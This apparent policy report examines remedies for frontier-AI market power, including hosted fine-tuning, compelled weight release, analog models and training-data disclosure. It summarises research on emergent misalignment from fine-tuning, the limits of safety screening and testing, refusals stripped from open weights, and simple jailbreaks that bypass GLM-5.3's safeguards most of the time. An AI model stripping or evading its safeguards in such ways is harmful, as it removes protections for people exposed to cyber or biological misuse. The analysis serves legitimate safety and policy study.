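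Repairing a misaligned model may be harder than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues reversed the effect of the insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) found that such rapid recovery largely disappeared when they controlled for response length. They reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. A host should therefore test a repaired model as thoroughly as a new one.

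### What screening and testing can catch

A host can check the customer's data before training and the model afterwards. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, describes automated checks at both stages for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. The training job fails if the data exceeds a set level of harm. Otherwise, the software holds simulated conversations with the model after training and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful.

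Screening data works best when individual examples are plainly harmful, and less well when each example looks acceptable but the model learns something harmful from all of them together. None of Microsoft's four categories covers insecure code or bad car advice, and even an expert could miss a subtle error. Adding categories would help, but a filter can't reliably determine why a customer wants to teach a model a skill with both harmless and harmful uses.

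Stricter screening also blocks legitimate work. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (2025), a question on Microsoft's support forum, Gabriela Ayala described a classifier whose training data failed the check for violence. Ayala's organisation needed the flagged examples and already had permission to change the filters on models it deployed, but that permission didn't cover training.

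Testing the finished model can reveal problems that nobody spotted in the data, but only for questions like those the testers ask. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that tuned models behaved worst on questions that the original model represented internally as close to the training data. A standard set of questions could therefore miss those on which a particular customer's model is most likely to fail. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also points out that two models with the same rate of misalignment may misbehave in entirely different ways, so a single score can hide important differences.

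Detecting rare failures requires large tests. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 1,000, a test with 300 randomly chosen questions has a 74% chance of finding no dangerous answers. The host would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

If these checks fail, the host still has the same controls as any API operator. Hosted fine-tuning therefore spreads hazardous capabilities more than a plain API does, but much less than releasing the weights. The added risk depends heavily on the model, so a host could reasonably let everyone tune a weak model but require identity checks and specialist review for one with strong capabilities in biology or hacking.

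A developer could use safety as a pretext for rejecting a rival's training jobs, just as it could for closing an account. Microsoft stores only the final verdict of its safety evaluation, which determines whether a customer may deploy the fine-tuned model. This protects the customer's data but leaves little for an independent reviewer to examine. A mandate could therefore let a customer disputing a rejection agree to share its data and the test results with the reviewer.

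### Independent hosts and secure hardware

A cloud company could host the model in the developer's place and let rivals adapt and run it without giving them a copy of the weights. Rivals could also use secure hardware, which would keep the weights encrypted except inside protected parts of the machine.

| Arrangement | Who holds usable weights | Who can cut a rival off | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
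| Developer's own servers | Developer | Developer | Exists, mostly for small or old models |
| Cloud partner | Developer and host | Host, or the developer if its contract allows | Exists under private contracts |
| Host serving rivals under a public order | Developer and host | Host, within limits set by the regulator | Only an idea |
| Secure hardware used by a rival | Developer; the rival has only an encrypted copy | Whoever controls the keys | Hardware exists; its use in a mandate is only an idea |

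Cloud partners already run models with considerable independence from their developers. Microsoft hosts other companies' models entirely on its own servers. The models don't connect to their developers while running, and Microsoft doesn't share customers' prompts with the developers. According to Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)*, partners set the retirement dates for Claude models on the platforms they operate.

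A second host can also set its own timetable for ending support. In 2025 Microsoft promised to keep supporting customers' fine-tuned models after the base models are retired. In February 2026 it also gave current customers more time to fine-tune GPT-4o (davevoutila, a Microsoft employee, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026). More than two months later, OpenAI told developers that it was closing its own fine-tuning platform.

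These hosts are less independent financially. *AI Neutrality* reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested billions in Anthropic. They also sell their own AI products, so a startup that moved from the developer to one of these hosts might only exchange one competitor for another. A regulator could instead choose a host with no such interests, but that host would need enough chips to serve a frontier model and enough security to protect it. Each extra host is also another place from which someone could steal the weights.

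Secure hardware could reduce the need to trust the host. The developer would send encrypted weights, and the machine would prove which software it was running before it received the decryption key. The approved software could train an adapter and answer requests, but would have no function for exporting the weights. Cloud companies already rent out such machines, mainly to customers with sensitive data.

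Using it to enforce a mandate would be harder. If the developer controlled the keys, it could still cut off a rival, so the regulator might give them to a third party. A determined attacker with physical access to the machine might find a flaw in its protection and steal the weights. The rival could still distil the model from its answers.

Encryption can protect the rival's training data from the developer as well, but then the developer's staff can't inspect it for signs of misuse. Automated checks could run inside the protected machine and report only whether the job passed. They would miss the same kinds of misuse as other automated screening, and fewer people could notice when they failed.

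## Release of the weights

A company that has a copy of a model's weights doesn't need the developer to keep serving the model. An order to publish the weights would free customers from the risks of an API, such as a closed account, deliberately slow service or a retired model, and would let other companies sell the same model. It would also end the developer's control over misuse, and nobody could reverse the release.

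### What holders can do

Anyone with the weights, the inference code and enough chips can host the model. A hospital could run it on its own machines without sending patient records outside, and a hosting company with a commercial licence could sell inference at its own price. Both could keep using a version after the developer retired it.

Holders of the weights can also alter the model much more deeply than hosted fine-tuning usually allows, for example by adjusting every weight or continuing pre-training on a neglected language. They can also study the model's internal calculations. A rival developer can use the model as a starting point for its own, or distil it more efficiently than it could from the text of answers alone, because it can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token.

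Developers often store each of a model's weights in 16 bits. Compressing the weights by rounding them to 8 bits halves the memory they need and makes the model cheaper to run. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an 8-bit version of Z.AI's model GLM-5.2. CAISI first reproduced Z.AI's results on two benchmarks to check that compression had not significantly reduced performance, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

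### The chips a large model needs

A model with one trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes if each weight is stored in 8 bits, or one byte. To answer quickly, a host has to hold all the weights in the fast memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of this memory and its newer B300 has 288, so holding the weights takes at least eight H200s or four B300s.

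| Model | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | H200s needed | B300s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights | 16 | 2,000 GB | 15 | 7 |
| 1 trillion weights | 8 | 1,000 GB | 8 | 4 |
| 1 trillion weights | 4 | 500 GB | 4 | 2 |
| 3 trillion weights | 8 | 3,000 GB | 22 | 11 |

These are minimums, since the host also needs memory for every conversation in progress. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which reduces calculation but not the memory needed, because the next token may need different weights.

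A trillion-weight model fits on one standard server, which holds eight accelerators. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a hosting company, a university or a mid-sized business could afford. Many more people could rent one. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, eight H200s cost $32 an hour, or about $280,000 a year if they run constantly. A hobbyist using 32-gigabyte gaming cards would need 32 of them to hold the model.

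The best open-weight models are now larger than this. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion weights (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). But smaller models soon gain the same abilities. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less (*Open-weight models*).

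### Prices and use

The best evidence on how open weights affect the market comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models and dozens of hosts. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) analyses OpenRouter data from May to September 2025, which covered just under 1% of the inference market.

Only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5, while 16 hosts offered DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model. The average price, weighted by usage, was $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. Nagle and Yue attribute most of this difference to competition among hosts. Their explanation is plausible, but they couldn't observe what closed models cost to run, and an open model's price was only weakly correlated with its number of hosts (−0.23). If a court made a dominant developer publish its weights, the price of using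 that model would probably fall, though perhaps by much less than these averages suggest.

Customers mostly stayed with closed models. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B scored higher than GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding and cost about a tenth as much, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more. After allowing for price and benchmark scores, Nagle and Yue estimated that customers used open models 63–88% less than closed ones.

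They then calculated what this cost customers. For each closed model, they looked for an open model that was both cheaper and better on a benchmark, and worked out the saving if everyone switched. The median saving was 70.6% of all spending on OpenRouter. Applied to an estimated $35.1 billion market for 2025, that comes to $24.8 billion. They estimated that existing users of open models were actually saving between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year.

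The larger figure is easy to misuse as an argument for a mandate. It measures what customers could already have saved by switching to models that were free to download, so publishing one more open model might change little. But customers may have stayed with a closed model because they trusted it or had built their software around it. If so, an order to publish that model would let them keep using it and move to a cheaper host.

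OpenRouter's customers have since shifted substantially toward open models. The venture investor Tunguz reported that in mid-2026 open-weight models handled 69.1% of the tokens that could be classed as open or closed, compared with about 21% in Nagle and Yue's data. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* attributes more than half of usage to Chinese developers alone. These customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so the wider market has probably moved less. Open models are also cheaper, so their share of revenue is probably smaller than their share of tokens.

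Only very heavy users or those with strict privacy needs would gain by running the model themselves. Renting eight H200 GPUs for a year costs $280,000, which would buy about 1.2 trillion tokens from a hosting company at $0.23 per million. Hosts also take responsibility for outages and security. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Nagle compared them to Red Hat, which sells support for the free Linux operating system.

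These figures exclude models that other people have adapted, which may be worth more than the savings on price. Alibaba said in April 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of its Qwen models. That shows how easily people can build on published weights, but a derivative may have no users.

### Who controls the chips and the downloads

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that publishing the weights would let companies with more chips serve the customers that Moonshot couldn't. Releasing weights therefore moves business towards whoever has the chips. If only a few cloud companies have enough of them, those companies can keep some of the savings.

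Distribution is concentrated too. Most of the prominent open models are on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish weights and the software for using them. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, which already dominates the market for accelerators, announced that it would buy the company for $12.93 billion. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) described the purchase as a way for Nvidia to increase its control over the software and tools that developers depend on. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026) reported that Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and that Nvidia promised not to make them use its hardware. Nvidia's competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm had invested in Hugging Face and will get some of the money, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026).

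Nvidia's deal to buy Hugging Face, which should close in the first half of 2027, won't give it control of the weights, because anyone can copy them to another site. But people use Hugging Face to find, compare and set up models, and Nvidia could favour models and tools that work best on its own chips without breaking its promise. It also has good reason to keep open models plentiful, since people need chips to run them. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* notes that Nvidia listed government limits on open or Chinese models as a risk to the business.

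A mandate could require the developer to publish its weights on several sites, with inference code that works on more than one company's chips. That would reduce dependence on Hugging Face, but it wouldn't increase the supply of chips.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The effect of a compulsory release depends on how far the dominant developer's model is ahead of those anyone can already download. A common measure of this lead is the time since a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this measure to an index that combines many benchmarks. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. It was still the best open model on 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model,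 Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap is wider for hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October 2026 that Z.AI's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months before. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 in mid-2026. It was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on a long simulated attack, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

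| Measurement | Ability | Open model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
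| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

How far open models appear to lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put them four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI's results suggest the same pattern. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between two recent Claude models at coding, but on a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and the better of the two Claude models scored 61%. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so private ones are probably a better guide. CAISI also put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

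All these measurements compare models that people outside the company could use or test. Developers may have stronger unreleased models, and the gap would be larger for an order that covered those.

### What tests of open models have found

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, it offered the model through its own service first and promised to release the weights 11 days later. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model in the interval. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

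The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The strongest models used 20 of them, on average, to run code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome. Kimi K3 never did so. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results show only that the model could attack small, poorly protected systems once it had a way in.

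Open models' refusals vary with how a request is phrased. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that CAISI had written to sound plainly malicious, but none of the ten technical tasks that involved building working attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though CAISI measured how detailed those answers were, not how accurate. The safety nonprofit SaferAI got no refusals on its hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

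These refusal rates matter mainly for people who use the model through somebody else's service, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. CAISI didn't test versions with the refusals removed, so its results are a lower limit on what a determined user could get from the model.

By September the gap on the most worrying skill had narrowed. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks without human help, as Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but Epoch AI found similar abilities. Its researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks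 before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

Releasing weights also helps defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after American models refused to help. Z.AI presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders but acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

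### Testing the worst case before release

Because anyone can retrain published weights, a developer needs to know what its model could do if someone retrained it to be dangerous. OpenAI tried to measure this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to web browsing, and in cybersecurity, by practising on hacking puzzles.

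The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. At most, gpt-oss slightly increased what people could do in biology with open models. The test was demanding because OpenAI's staff had more expertise and computing power than most attackers. But attackers have no deadline, and they can use training methods and tools developed after the test.

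A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data from which software had removed material related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of such material. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models protected by existing methods applied after pre-training, and they did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated tasks.

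The protection has an important gap, because the filtered models could use the missing information when the team supplied it in a prompt, as a search tool might. Larger models may also be able to work out more of what the filter removed. The method suits biology better than hacking, because hazardous biology is a fairly distinct body of knowledge, while a model that writes and repairs software well has already learned much of what an attacker needs.

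Filtering also has to happen before training. A court that ordered the release of an existing model could add this protection only by making the developer train a new one. A legislature could give developers notice that future models would become public, so that they could filter the training data for those models.

### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3's launch set off an argument in the United States about whether the government should restrict open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese developers, and a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's best model. On 24 July more than 200 companies and organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

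The signatories argued that open weights let startups and public institutions build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They acknowledged that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they thought closed models also had risks, since a few companies become single points of failure and outsiders can't examine what goes wrong. They argued that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They asked the government to widen access to computing power, avoid premature restrictions and base protections on demonstrated harms. They also defended distillation as a normal technique, but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

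Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never called for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). He wanted export controls on powerful chips, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. Open weights were a particular concern because a developer can't revoke access or improve the safeguards after release.

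OpenAI signed the letter, but it also warned about distillation and wanted open models to fit within a national framework that it didn't describe. Dean Ball, who had drafted the transparency bill with four distribution modes and now worked for OpenAI, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

Critics suspected both companies' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and others warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, feared that researchers would lose models they could modify and study, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Other advocates worried that treating distillation as theft would lead to restrictions on independently built models.

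Both sides had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while many of the letter's signatories sell the chips, hosting and software that open models need. OpenRouter's prices support the signatories' claim about competition, and the tests of GLM-5.3 support Amodei's concern about safeguards. The two sides disagreed mainly over whether the government should wait for demonstrated harm or require tests first. Testing first is safer because nobody can undo a release.

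### When release is compulsory

The July dispute was about models that developers had chosen to publish. Neither the signatories nor Anthropic proposed forcing a company to publish a model, and not all of the arguments for tolerating voluntary release apply to a mandate.

A company that publishes weights voluntarily can test the model first and keep it private if the results are bad. OpenAI's worst-case study contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. An order to publish would take away that choice unless it included a safety exception. That exception would give the dominant developer a reason to exaggerate the danger, so an independent party would need to check its tests.

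Voluntarily released models also usually appear some months after closed models with similar abilities. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get comparable tools without safeguards. After announcing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic restricted it to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared. An order to publish the weights of Mythos Preview immediately would have given attackers the model on the same day as defenders.

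The jump would also have been unusually large. On CAISI's measure of skill at building attacks on Chrome, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2, then probably the best open model, scored 21%. CAISI had turned off the filters around the American models to measure their full abilities, so the comparison gives some idea of what people would have gained from the weights. Removing the refusals trained into Mythos Preview might have raised its score further.

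Developers that publish by choice usually expect something in return. Jamison and Yu (2026) estimated in *Competing for the Future of AI* that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half its immediate costs, so these developers must be counting on later gains. A dominant developer with a profitable API may expect no such gains, and a regulator would have to consider how that developer will pay for its next model.

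### Narrower orders

A court could make the developer license its weights to a few vetted rivals instead of the public. These companies would run the model behind their own filters and could close the accounts of people who misused it. The order would have to leave them free to set their own prices, because otherwise customers would get more choice of cloud company but no cheaper model. Nagle and Yue found that the five services that offered Claude Sonnet 4 all charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

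Adding recipients also raises the risk of theft. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a 2% chance of a theft in any year, independent of the others. With three recipients, the chance of at least one theft within two years is about 11%. With ten recipients over five years, it is about 64%. A drafter should therefore limit the number of recipients as well as check their security.

A delayed release would let the developer earn back some of its costs and give defenders time to prepare. Moonshot already uses short delays. It began selling API access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A mandate could set a longer delay and let an independent tester extend it.

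The right delay before releasing weights differs between abilities. If open models are about four months behind in general but six or seven months behind at hacking, then after a five-month delay they would already match the released model at most tasks. Rivals would gain little from the release, but the model would still be a month or two ahead of other open models at hacking. A fixed delay can't deal with this well. It would be better to publish the weights only once a test shows that the model poses little marginal risk in the most dangerous fields, with a fixed minimum delay to protect the developer's income.

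Publishing older models is safer still, and it would help customers who depend on them. Companies that fine-tuned GPT-4o will lose their tuned models when OpenAI retires it in January 2027. An order to publish a model's weights on retirement, along with each customer's own adapter, would let those companies move to another host. It wouldn't help anyone compete at the frontier, and it would add little danger because much stronger open models exist. The regulator should still test for unusual abilities, because an old model can remain the best at something.

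Another proposal, *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay et al., 2025), would keep the main model private but require the developer to publish a small imitation of it. This analog would be 0.5–5% of the original's size, trained in a similar way and distilled from it, and released one to three months after it. For a model with one trillion weights, the analog would have 5 to 50 billion. At 8 bits per weight, even the largest would fit on one H200, and the smallest would run on a good laptop.

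The proposal is mainly meant to help safety researchers, who could study the analog and apply what they learned to the larger model. This works only if the two models behave alike, and they may not. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment in only two open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, four times the size of the largest analog in this example. Researchers who studied only the analog might conclude that the original was safe to fine-tune.

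For competition, an analog would be most useful to companies that want a cheap model for a narrow task, and to hosts that serve them. It would do little for a rival that needs frontier performance. It could still be dangerous despite its small size, because distillation can pass on hazardous knowledge and far more people could run and alter it. Filtering the analog's training data, including the answers it takes from the larger model, could reduce the biological risk and would cost the developer much less than retraining the original.

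## Disclosure of training data

A company that receives a model's training data still has to pay for training, whereas it could run the model at once if it received the weights. An order to disclose data would therefore help fewer rivals than an order to release weights, and more slowly. It would usually be less dangerous too, although some biological data is an exception. The order would also need to define "disclosure", which could mean a form a few pages long or a full copy of the training data.

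### Five kinds of training data

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions five kinds of data. Some would be much harder for a rival to obtain than others.

| Kind | What OpenAI reports using | How a rival could get its own |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages) and pages from OpenAI's own crawler | Download the archive or run a crawler |
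| Licensed and private material | Partners' archives, and datasets from unnamed third parties | Buy a licence, if the owner will sell one |
| Human feedback and examples | Examples of office work made with experienced professionals | Hire people with the same skills |
| Synthetic data | Outputs of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models | Generate it with an open-weight model, or with a closed one if its terms allow |
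| User interaction data | Conversations in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Attract users |

Web text is the easiest training data to get, but getting it is becoming harder. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that website owners had fully closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web dataset, and more than 28% of its most important sources. Most of these restrictions were about a year old. A newcomer now needs permission to collect text that developers who crawled the sites earlier already have.

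A rival can buy human feedback, but it has to pay what the first developer paid and work out which tasks to give the experts. User interaction data is the hardest to obtain because a developer needs users to collect it. It can also be valuable. In September 2025, the startup Cursor reported that after it retrained its code-suggestion model on programmers' reactions to earlier suggestions, the model made 21% fewer suggestions and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

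### From a summary to the whole dataset

A public summary describes the training data in general terms. A rival can learn from it which broad sources a developer used, and sometimes which other models were used to generate data, but can't rebuild the dataset or the model from it.

A description of the training data that is detailed enough for someone to rebuild the model, such as the "data information" in the Open Source AI Definition, also explains how the developer chose, filtered and labelled the data. A company with its own crawler, chips and engineers could repeat those steps on its own data, but an application maker would have little use for them.

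A full list of sources gives the address of every web page and the name of every dataset and supplier. A rival could crawl the same pages, though the Open Source Initiative warns that such data degrades as pages move or disappear. The rival would also learn whom to approach for licensed material. The list would be nearly useless for feedback and user data, because a rival who knows that some training examples came from ChatGPT conversations still doesn't have those conversations.

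A rival that received the dataset itself could skip the collecting and cleaning, remove the parts it didn't want and add its own. Copying the data would be cheap, since the 15 trillion tokens behind the first Apertus models would take up roughly 60 terabytes at four bytes each, which fits on three large hard drives. Only this level of disclosure would also give a rival the feedback and user records.

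### What European law requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who puts a new general-purpose model, open or closed, on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form and explains its aims, which include helping copyright owners enforce their rights and making markets more competitive, for example by showing whether a developer distilled another company's model or trained on data from users of its own products.

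The form requires the most detail about web pages the developer crawled. The developer must name its crawlers, give the collection dates and list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The developer must also name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of its public data of a given type, such as text or images.

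A developer can disclose much less about its other training data. For commercially licensed material, it only has to state whether it has licences and which types of data they cover. For user data, it has to describe the products that the data came from. For synthetic data, it must name any models on the market that generated the data. It reports the total amount of each type of data in one of three bands. For text, the highest band starts at 10 trillion tokens. It can keep the proportions of the mixture secret.

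The form is therefore more informative about data that a rival could get anyway than about data that a rival would struggle to get. The European Commission designed it this way to protect trade secrets. That is a reasonable choice in a law written mainly for copyright owners, but it gives the summary little value as a competition measure.

The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

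### What developers have published in Europe

Five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reported that it had found 39 summaries and thought about 20 more were missing. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) graded 38 of the 39. Most got a C for transparency and between C and D for usefulness. No developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the form explicitly calls for them. Most named Common Crawl but not which of its many versions they had used, so an outsider couldn't look up the pages. The lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. That matters for the dispute over distillation, because a company that trained its model on Claude's answers would have to name Claude on the form.

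OpenAI published its training data summary for GPT-6 Astra in September, a day before the model's release. The summary describes categories such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories" instead of listing domains. OpenAI ticked neither yes nor no when asked whether it had licensed data commercially, and added a box marked "Other".

The only public dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl. For text, the 3% rule may allow this. If Common Crawl made up 95% of the public text, at most one other dataset could be large enough to require naming. But OpenAI also reports using public image, video and audio datasets, and names none of them. The rule allows that only if OpenAI used at least 34 datasets of each type, with none above 3%.

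Good grades for a summary measure how well a developer filled in the form, and don't necessarily mean that a rival would learn much from it. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the grading method, which scores a document on up to 242 points. In an early trial on five documents, Apertus scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while a data sheet for Microsoft's Phi-4, which may not have been meant as an official summary, scored 33% and 25%. Bria AI, which makes image models, scored 87% and 95%, even though it trained only on licensed data, about which the form requires almost no information.

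### California's law and the xAI lawsuit

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect in January 2026. It covers generative AI systems made available to Californians since 2022, regardless of the developer's size. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics developers must disclose, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it contains personal information. The law sets no penalties, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

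The text of AB 2013 goes further than the European form in some respects, since it covers the owners of datasets and doesn't exempt licensed ones. But it requires only a "high-level summary" and provides no template. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems together and gives the size of their datasets as "trillions of tokens". PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found Anthropic's first filing similarly general. The dates are also hard to interpret. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's Californian document dates the start of data collection to around 2018, whereas the European summary for GPT-6 Astra dates the crawled data back to March 2013, before OpenAI existed.

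Elon Musk's company xAI sued three days before California's training data law took effect. In its complaint, xAI argued that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It also argued that forcing a company to reveal them takes its property without compensation, and that the law is too vague and compels speech in breach of the First Amendment.

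In March 2026 a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land, the judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found that xAI had described its secrets only in general terms. xAI hadn't claimed that its datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way, and it acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap. On free speech, the judge treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, but that wasn't enough to block the law.

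xAI appealed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), from a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports a relaxed standard for laws that require accurate information about commercial products. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November, and one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court hadn't ruled by 28 November, so the law still applies.

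xAI's trade secret argument would be stronger against a mandate to publish whole datasets. California could reply that a high-level summary reveals no particular secret, but a copy of the dataset plainly would. xAI also told the appeals court that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. If so, disclosure would help competitors, which is what a competition authority would want. An order that gave the data to a few rivals in confidence might also raise fewer free speech problems than a duty to publish.

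### Is data a barrier to entry?

The case for compelling disclosure depends on whether a lack of data keeps companies with enough money, staff and chips from competing. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that it doesn't, because new companies can scrape the web, buy datasets or generate their own. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its competitors, but by November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat it. Google and Meta, which had far more user data than OpenAI, were among those trying to catch up. The paper also argues that suitable data matters more than plentiful data, especially for specialised models, and that forcing companies to share data would discourage them from collecting it.

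More recent events mostly support the Mercatus Center on market entry. Moonshot AI, founded in 2023, now has an open-weight model only about three months behind the best closed ones. But if Anthropic's accusations are right, Moonshot got part of its training data from Claude, which suggests it lacked data it couldn't easily make itself. The Mercatus Center also overstates its case by describing GPT-4 as trained entirely on public web data. OpenAI's 2023 technical report also mentions data licensed from third parties.

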